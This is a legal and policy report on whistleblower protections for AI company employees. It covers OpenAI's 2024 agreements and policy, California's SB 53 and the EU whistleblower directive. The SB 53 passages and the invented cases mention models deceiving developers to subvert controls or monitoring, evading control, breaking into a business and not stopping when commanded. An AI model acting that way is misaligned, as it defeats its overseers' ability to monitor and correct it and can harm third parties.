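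OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the signatories offered few details, but acknowledged that their agreements might explain why. In the accompanying interviews, Kokotajlo's one specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later reversed its denial.

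The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn thought that the signatories underestimated existing law. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) cites his argument that about 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions to at-will employment, and that these should cover a valid warning to the authorities about a possible catastrophe even if nobody has broken a law. He may be right, but an employee would have had to risk her career to test this. His argument also concerned reports to authorities, so it did not settle the dispute over disclosures to newspapers.

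### Objections to public disclosure

Companies have good reason to resist the fourth principle, because publication can permanently destroy a trade secret. The third principle excludes trade secrets, but the fourth does not, and Saunders confirmed that it covers every kind of confidential information related to a concern. A company that had spent years and large sums on a training method could lose its advantage because one employee thought the method was dangerous, even if she turned out to be wrong.

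Some of the information could also be dangerous. An employee might quote a model's answers to show that it helps with building weapons, or describe a security weakness that a thief could exploit to show that a company guards its model weights badly. A regulator can receive this material in confidence, whereas a newspaper's readers include people who might misuse it. Frequent leaks could even make companies less safe if managers responded by restricting test results to a few trusted people, because fewer colleagues could then notice a problem.

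Selective leaks are harder to guard against. An employee sees only some of the evidence and chooses which of it to publish. She may have missed a later test that resolved the problem, or may want to reopen in public an argument she lost internally. The company may be unable to correct her without revealing more secrets. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, which a determined critic could apply to almost any product decision. The letter also did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The condition restrains an employee very little if she decides, but leaves her without protection when she most needs it if the company does.

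These objections are strong against publishing technical details but much weaker against revealing that an incident happened. An engineer whose model broke into a real business could tell a reporter about the break-in without explaining how the model got in. That would embarrass her employer but give competitors and attackers almost no useful information. A narrower rule could keep the method confidential but protect her for disclosing that a serious incident happened, once the company and a regulator had failed to respond. Someone other than the company and the regulator would still have to decide whether they had failed.

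### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public, a dismissal at OpenAI showed how differently a company and an employee can see the same disclosure. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation into alleged leaks. Both had worked on the company's team for controlling AI systems smarter than humans. The report did not specify what they had allegedly leaked.

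Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material, which he considered normal practice at the company. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was a main reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again.

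OpenAI told The New York Times in July that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure. It said it appreciated the concerns but disagreed with his description of its security.

In both accounts of his dismissal, Aschenbrenner shared something with outsiders. The accounts differ on whether it was confidential and on whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he had never written to the board. Federal investigators could answer a question like the second at Millstone because they had access to the supervisor's records and could compare the dates. The public has only the two accounts, which are not enough to determine whether OpenAI would have dismissed Aschenbrenner anyway.

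Even if his account is accurate, his claim under section 1102.5 would have been uncertain. Writing to the board would presumably have counted as an internal report, but a company does not usually break the law by protecting its own secrets poorly. The section would probably not have covered sending the document to outside researchers, because it does not list them among the protected recipients.

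### SEC Rule 21F-17 and the July 2024 complaint

In July, whistleblowers turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, including its ban on companies deceiving investors. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose breaks the rule.

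The rule applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. OpenAI was private in 2024, but it sold equity to investors and gave it to employees. If it had falsely told investors that a model had passed safety tests, an employee who knew the truth would have had a possible securities violation to report. The rule would not have helped an employee who knew of a danger about which nobody had misled investors, and it does not protect disclosures to newspapers.

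ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, who had recently filed a formal complaint. Lawmakers quoted its four main allegations in a letter to Altman published by the U.S. Senate (2024). The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

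- forbade disparagement without exempting reports of securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee disclosed confidential information to federal authorities;
- made employees keep secret agreements that themselves violated securities law;
- made employees give up the payments that Congress had created to encourage reporting.

The last allegation concerned the SEC's rewards for whistleblowers. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. People who expect reporting to end their careers may do it only because they could receive a reward, so a contract that takes away the reward can discourage them even if it leaves them free to report.

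The exit release that Vox published only partly supports the allegations. It required written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before an employee disclosed confidential information, but it also said that nothing in it prevented the employee from informing a federal agency. OpenAI could have cited that sentence against the first two allegations. The waiver of money was harder to defend. OpenAI might have argued that the waiver covered only money from the company, not SEC rewards, which come from a government fund. But a departing employee with seven days to sign could hardly have been expected to work that out, and the SEC considers whether a contract impedes reports, not whether the company could win a dispute over its meaning.

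The SEC had already penalised a private company over a similar waiver. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards. Those agreements, like OpenAI's, said that employees could still file charges with an agency. Penalties have varied widely. In the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses not to discuss internal investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of anyone KBR had stopped from reporting. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that kept clients from approaching the SEC on their own initiative.

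A penalty near the lower end would have been small for OpenAI, which Vox said was worth about $80 billion. An SEC order could still have mattered to employees, because the agency often requires companies to amend their contracts and notify the people who signed them. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential and does not usually announce when it closes one without charges, so the public may not learn the outcome of a complaint like this.

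### OpenAI's October 2024 policy

The lawmakers who wrote to Altman in August also asked about OpenAI's internal reporting channels. OpenAI had told senators that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, before the first Vox report. The lawmakers asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had suffered for making one.

In October, OpenAI (2024) set out its rules in a three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*. Staff could go to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Integrity Line. The policy forbade retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded, and barred staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI also said it did not prohibit reports to any national, federal, state or local agency that enforces laws. The policy covered "extended workers"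 as well as employees, so it appears to include at least some of the contractors whom section 1102.5 leaves out.

The policy was weakest on dangers that broke no rule. It listed AI safety among its examples of concerns, but defined AI safety concerns as violations of law, regulation or company policy. It promised a fair and timely investigation of alleged misconduct, while concerns about research plans, product launches and other business decisions went to the teams responsible for them. If an engineer believed a model was too dangerous to launch, but no company policy forbade the launch, the people considering her concern could be the same people who had set the launch date.

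Several practical matters also remained vague:

- The policy set no deadline for acknowledging, investigating or answering a report.
- It said that some categories of concern went to the audit committee of the board, but did not name them.
- A person who gave her name might hear about the results "on a case-by-case basis", so she could not count on learning whether anyone had acted.
- It asked staff not to carry out their own investigations, without saying how much a safety tester could check before reporting.
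- It did not mention former employees, who had written much of the Right to Warn letter.

By then OpenAI had largely accepted the letter's first principle, since it had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause and promised not to cancel vested equity. It had only partly accepted the second. The Integrity Line took anonymous reports, but the policy did not provide for sending them to a regulator or an independent organisation at the same time, or explain how staff could verify that the line was anonymous. The policy also did not protect disclosures to the public.

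The lawmakers had also asked whether OpenAI's employee handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. The October policy did not specify how it related to the confidentiality agreements staff had signed when they joined, so a cautious employee still had reason to show both documents to a lawyer before reporting anything outside the company.

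## California's SB 53 and its rules for employee reports

In 2024, an AI company employee who reported a danger had little legal protection if nobody had broken a law. California narrowed that gap with SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act makes some safety failures violations of state law, which any employee can report with protection. It also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

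### How the bill became narrower

Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, based SB 53 on their report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the concessions to opponents in later versions of the bill. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

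Anthropic supported the bill, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. In an interview that November, Wiener could not recall key details of the amendments, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted it 29 to 8 (Plural Policy, *SB 53*, 2025).

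The Act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, based on public information about companies' training, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since.

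### Critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, gives four kinds of critical safety incident that a company must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
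3. The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only deception can qualify before anyone has come to harm.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

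- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

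These definitions leave out many serious failures. In the hypothetical case of the engineer whose model broke into a real business, nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Her employer would probably not have to report the break-in under the Act unless the model had also deceived the company about what it was doing.

The Act has a separate, slightly wider definition of critical safety incidents for its employee provisions. It covers foundation models, including those below the 10^26 threshold, and it includes theft of weights that causes only property damage. If thieves stole a model's weights and used them to empty bank accounts, the developer might not have to report the theft, but an employee responsible for preventing it could still qualify for whistleblower protection.

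### The company's duty to report

Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, a frontier developer must report it to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report as it learns more.

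If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an authority suited to the emergency within 24 hours. This could be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be OES. But this rule applies only once an incident has occurred, which, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, usually means that somebody has already been harmed, except in cases of deception. A company may therefore have no duty under the Act to warn anyone that it expects a model to cause its first injury the next day.

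Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to OES, but the office must review only the reports that developers send. Those reports are exempt from public records requests, so an employee cannot use such a request to check whether her company has filed one. OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour after an incident.

If a large frontier developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision does not mention them.

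Large developers have other duties whose breach an employee could report. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send OES summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether they follow their framework, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

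A large frontier developer that ignores its own framework now breaks state law, so California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports the violation to the authorities.

### Covered employees and protected recipients

California's *SB 53* added its employee protections to the Labor Code as section 1107.1. They apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

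It is not yet clear exactly which employees the law covers. On a narrow reading, it covers only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI notes a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the employee provisions cover theft of model weights that causes property loss. It thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects a court may have to decide.

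The section forbids a frontier developer to punish a covered employee for taking her concern to:

- her manager or anyone else with authority over her;
- another covered employee with the power to look into the problem or fix it;
- the attorney general;
- a federal authority.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act's rules for developers or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. She can go straight to the authorities, whereas New York law generally requires employees to tell their employer first.

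Companies report incidents to OES, but section 1107.1 does not include it in the list of recipients, so the section does not protect an employee who reports a catastrophic danger there. She would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers only reports of legal violations. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, questions whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The second question is easier to answer, because section 1107.1 lets covered employees use the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. An employee who wants to approach Congress should ask a lawyer first.

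### Contracts and notices

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures. It also may not sign a contract that prevents her from making disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. A non-disclosure agreement that barred her from sending the attorney general test results about a catastrophic danger would therefore violate the Act even if the company never enforced it.

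The nuclear industry's rule goes further than SB 53, since it also forbids agreements that restrict or discourage reports. A contract might require an employee to tell the legal department before she contacts the attorney general. That would probably discourage her, but lawyers could dispute whether it "prevents" her from reporting.

Every frontier developer must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can keep a notice posted in its workplaces, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to all covered employees who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that they acknowledge it.

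A company that chooses to send individual notices must decide which employees it considers covered. An employee could use her notice as evidence if the company later claimed she was not covered. Not receiving a notice is weak evidence that an employee isn't covered, because the company may have read the definition too narrowly.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act's rules for developers. The company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken.

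The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the Act does not expressly forbid doing so. The Institute for Law & AI regards these quarterly updates as a check on the reporting channel because directors can see what employees are worried about and how managers responded.

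The Act does not specify who should run the channel. A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might later become the subject of a report. The Act also does not require the company to open the channel to employees who are not covered.

### Suing over retaliation

If a company punishes a covered employee, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

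Suppose a company cuts a researcher's job in a round of layoffs two months after her report, and she shows that the report contributed to the decision. The company's performance reviews persuade the court that she would probably have lost her job anyway. The company would still lose, because it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than "probably." The same standard applies to employers when employees sue under section 1102.5.

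The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. To grant it, the court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. An order that restored her job could help an AI researcher more than damages several years later, since it might let her shares continue to vest and keep her working in the field. The company could still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

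If an employee wins her lawsuit, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. SB 53 does not protect her family members, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

### Four invented cases

A safety researcher at a large frontier developer finds that an unreleased model gives testers expert-level help with making a virus more dangerous. The team that decides on launches concludes that the model falls just below the danger threshold in the company's framework. The company has followed its rules and described the results honestly, so she has no violation to report. She thinks the threshold is wrong and sends her results to California's attorney general. Section 1107.1 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model creates a specific and substantial danger of the required scale. Before 2026, she would have had no such protection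 under California's general whistleblower law. She would still lack this protection if she sent her results to OES instead.

A salesperson at the same company learns that one of its models, which a customer was using to run warehouse machinery, did not stop when commanded and broke a worker's arm. The company's engineers confirmed the cause three weeks ago, and a colleague tells her that the legal department has decided not to report it. She is not a covered employee, but the 15-day reporting deadline has passed, and failing to report a loss of control that causes bodily injury violates state law. Section 1102.5 therefore protects her if she tells OES, the attorney general or her manager. The company might argue that the event was an ordinary malfunction, since the Act does not define "loss of control", but she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Neither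 section would protect her if she had instead reported a catastrophic risk without a violation. California employers must display a general notice of whistleblower rights, but SB 53 requires its additional notice only for covered employees, so she may not know which of these reports is protected.

A self-employed biologist on a three-month contract runs the same virus tests as the safety researcher and reaches the same conclusion. If he tells the attorney general, the company can end his contract without violating section 1107.1, because he is not an employee. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that the Act covers certain contractors. His three-month contract would make that argument difficult. Ganz and Koch add that legislators removed protections for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. A developer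 can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking its concerns to a regulator or to the developer's own board.

If the safety researcher sends her virus results to a newspaper, neither section protects that disclosure, even if the danger is imminent. If she went to the attorney general in March and the newspaper in June, the company could lawfully punish her for the June disclosure but not for the March report. If it dismissed her in July, the two sides would probably dispute which disclosure was the reason. Once she had shown that the March report contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the newspaper disclosure alone.

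### Is the threshold for catastrophic risk too high?

The Act's harm threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so it is slightly less strict than the 50-death threshold critics often describe. Luskin considers the threshold arbitrary and expects companies to litigate over each of its qualifications. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will keep quiet because they cannot estimate how much harm a new kind of danger might cause. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, can protect a report of significant danger to a single person.

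The other parts of the definition also exclude large dangers. The deaths must arise from a single incident, so the definition might not cover a model that threatened hundreds of lives in separate ways and at different times. It excludes a cyberattack that a human directs, however damaging, unless the danger fits another category.

Under the Act, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof that more than 50 people would be killed or seriously hurt. The harm from an engineered virus could easily exceed that threshold. As Luskin objects, reasonable cause demands more than a good-faith belief, but the Institute for Law & AI describes it as a standard generally favourable to whistleblowers, and California already used it.

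The legislature chose a high threshold because it wanted a light-touch law about extreme risks, and a lower threshold would have required companies to assess and report many more dangers. But it could have lowered the threshold for employee reports alone. An employee who warns the attorney general that a model might kill 20 people creates little extra work for her company, and the public has no obvious interest in letting the company dismiss her for it. The threshold probably matters least for the worst dangers and most for intermediate ones, such as a model that could disable a single hospital's equipment.

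Luskin also objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity. Her example is the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously harmed people's health. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Someone working on a government project may therefore have fewer rights than a colleague testing the same model for commercial use.

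### "Good faith" and "reasonable cause"

A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the section if the company identifies and punishes her.

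For instance, a new member of a safety team might see an alarming test result and report it the same evening because she sincerely believes it shows a catastrophic danger. Any experienced colleague would have noticed that the test had malfunctioned, so a court might find that she acted in good faith but without reasonable cause.

A lower standard for using the channel makes some sense, since a company should want to hear early warnings and can check them itself. A higher standard for legal protection could discourage careless accusations. That argument is stronger for reports to the authorities than for internal reports, where the company loses little more than the time it takes to check them. A company can protect employees who meet only the lower standard by promising not to punish any good-faith report. OpenAI's October 2024 policy promised this even for concerns that proved unfounded,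 but an employee might find a company's promise harder to enforce than a statute.

### A $10,000 penalty for retaliation

Under the Labor Code, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with the $1 million maximum for failing to report an incident or follow the company's own framework. A large frontier developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $10,000 fine is at most 0.002% of what it takes in each year.

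Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide for employers, mentions the $1 million penalty among the consequences of failing to comply. But the Act attaches that penalty to the duties on frameworks, public statements and incident reports, which are in a different code from the employee provisions. Dismissing a whistleblower does not by itself trigger the penalty. A company might incur it indirectly by breaking a promise in its published framework to provide a reporting channel free of retaliation.

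Private lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent than either penalty. An employee who loses $1.25 million in unvested shares may claim far more than $10,000. Luskin complains that the Act does not specify compensatory damages, punitive damages or back pay, which leaves more for the parties to dispute. But the Act's remedies add to those available under other laws, and California's courts already allow claims for dismissals that violate public policy.

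The Act lets companies require employees to settle disputes before a private arbitrator, as OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements did. Arbitration may weaken this deterrent, because it keeps a company's internal documents out of open court.

### Identifying anonymous reporters

The Act requires an anonymous channel but does not expressly forbid a company from identifying who used it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel. Readers of the quarterly reports may also recognise a writer from her style or the meetings she mentions.

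Retaliating against a covered employee who had reasonable cause for her report remains illegal whether or not she gave her name. She may also be able to argue that a reporting channel is not "reasonable" if the company tries to identify the people who use it, although no court seems to have ruled on this. But once her managers know who she is, they can penalise her in ways that are difficult to prove, such as leaving her out of important projects. The law could easily have included an explicit ban on trying to identify these employees, since OpenAI's 2024 policy already contained one.

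An employee who contacts the state instead has somewhat more protection. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the attorney general must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from public records requests. The attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The Act does not list the reporter's confidentiality as something to consider.

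### Leaving the warning to employees

Ganz and Koch's broader criticism is that companies must report incidents and summarise their risk assessments, but do not have to give the authorities details of a specific risk before it causes harm. This leaves employees to disclose such risks, which could damage their careers, and they may doubt that it will achieve anything. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

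They hope that the Act will force California to build its own expertise, and they report that the attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. They also suggest that OES could demand more detailed risk assessments from companies. The Act's text gives that idea only limited support, because it requires OES to set up a way for companies to submit summaries of their assessments but does not clearly let it dictate what the assessments contain.

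### Amendments, guidance and figures in 2026

The California legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53's employee provisions in 2026. The employment bills covered in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) concern automated dismissal decisions and workplace surveillance. The governor's deadline for signing the session's bills passed on 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so further changes are unlikely before 2027.

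The Act does not require the attorney general to publish guidance on who counts as a covered employee. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definitions of covered employee or catastrophic risk. Employees who want to know what those terms mean will probably have to wait for a court ruling or a new bill.

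In 2026, the state did not have to publish any figures on reports. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general will report annually on disclosures by covered employees, and OES will report annually on critical safety incidents. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The attorney general's report will cover only disclosures that the office has reviewed, so it will omit concerns that employees raised only inside their companies or with federal agencies. It also need not count reports from people like the salesperson, who are not covered employees.

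## The European Union's whistleblower rules and the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The European Union protects AI whistleblowers mainly through a general law that covers many industries. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblowing Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, nuclear safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects far more people than California's SB 53, but unlike SB 53, it does not protect people who report a danger that breaks no rule.

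A directive requires each EU member state to pass laws to carry it out. An employee who suffers retaliation therefore normally sues under her own country's whistleblower law, which must meet the directive's minimum requirements. The states had until December 2021 to comply.

### Who the directive protects

The directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The self-employed biologist on a three-month contract, whom SB 53 leaves out, would have the same protection in the EU as a permanent member of the safety team.

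The protection also extends to people and companies that could suffer for someone else's report, including colleagues who help the reporter, relatives who might face retaliation at work, and companies that the reporter owns or works for. If an employee of an outside testing firm goes to a regulator, an AI company is not allowed to cancel the firm's contract in response. Koivula and Koch point out in their guide to the directive for AI insiders that only individuals count as helpers, so an organisation that advises whistleblowers is not protected in that role.

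To qualify for protection, the reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it concerned a breach the directive covers. A breach can be an act that is unlawful or one that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. She can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, or an attempt to hide one. An engineer could therefore report a plan to skip a compulsory risk assessment before anyone acts on the plan.

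### Reports to the employer or to an authority

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They can run it themselves or hire an outside firm, and those with fewer than 250 workers can share staff and other resources for receiving and investigating reports. The channel must be open to the company's workers. The company can choose whether to let contractors and former staff use it, so a contractor may have legal protection but no internal channel.

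The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why. National authorities that receive reports have the same deadlines, but can take six months to respond in justified cases.

These deadlines are too slow for some AI incidents. If an engineer reports a model's break-in nine days before the model launches, her employer could acknowledge the report on the seventh day and tell her nothing more until long after the launch. The directive requires the company to follow up diligently, but not to delay the launch.

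The EU's whistleblower directive lets an employee report internally first or go straight to an authority. Member states must encourage her to report internally where the company can deal with the problem and she sees no risk of retaliation, but she does not have to do so.

Nobody may reveal a whistleblower's identity, or details from which others could work it out, to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle reports unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The main exception is for investigations and court cases in which the law requires disclosure. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but a person who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected.

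### When a reporter can go public

Unlike the Californian and New York laws, the directive protects some disclosures to the public. A person who goes public qualifies in any of these situations:

- she has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage;
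- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or would probably achieve little because, for instance, someone might destroy the evidence.

An employee whose company ignores her internal report must normally report to an authority before she goes to a journalist. The Right to Warn letter didn't specify when other processes count as having failed, and the directive's deadlines partly settle this. If the authority responds on time but does little, people can still disagree about whether its action was "appropriate", and the employee may have to decide whether to go public before a court can rule on that question.

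The protection can cover an employee who discloses trade secrets or other confidential information if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who told a newspaper that her company had hidden a break-in by its AI model would probably meet this test. If she also published the technique the model had used, she would have to explain why readers needed it. The directive does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

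### Retaliation and contracts

The directive's list of prohibited retaliation includes dismissal, lower pay, bad references, ostracism, blacklisting across an industry and refusal to renew a temporary contract. The directive also prohibits threats of retaliation and failed attempts at it. The list does not mention equity, but it includes financial loss, so cancelling a reporter's shares because of her report should qualify as retaliation.

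An employee who sues has to show only that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California, she would also have to prove that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The directive does not specify how strong the employer's evidence must be, so California may be stricter with employers on that point.

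No contract, policy, condition of employment or arbitration agreement signed before a dispute can waive or limit these rights. SB 53 does allow such arbitration agreements. The waiver and arbitration clause in OpenAI's 2024 exit release should therefore have had no effect on an EU employee's claim under the directive.

Member states must also penalise companies that hinder reports, retaliate, reveal a whistleblower's identity or bring vexatious lawsuits against them. The directive lets each state set the amounts. States must also penalise people who knowingly report false information, but not those who make an honest mistake on reasonable grounds.

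### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. Most of the Act, including Article 87, applies from 2 August 2026, as set out in the timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to follow the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2025. For a year after that, an employee could know that her company was breaking these rules and have no clear protection for reporting it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (November 2025) argued that the directive already applied because the AI Act is a product safety law. Koivula and Koch said more cautiously that some AI problems might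 already qualify under product safety, consumer protection or data protection law.

The Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 87 or the date it starts to apply. The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include none to the articles between 77 and 95, and the changes to the timetable concern other provisions.

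The omnibus did affect what an employee can report, by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, including some used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons for changes. An employee who finds in December 2026 that a recruitment system would fail these rules has no breach of them to report yet, though the system may violate another law.

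The omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sole responsibility for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, with some exceptions. An insider concerned about both a company's model and its chatbot can therefore usually report to one authority.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool for insiders on 24 November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the tool's intended users. Users must have a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or AI systems the Office supervises.

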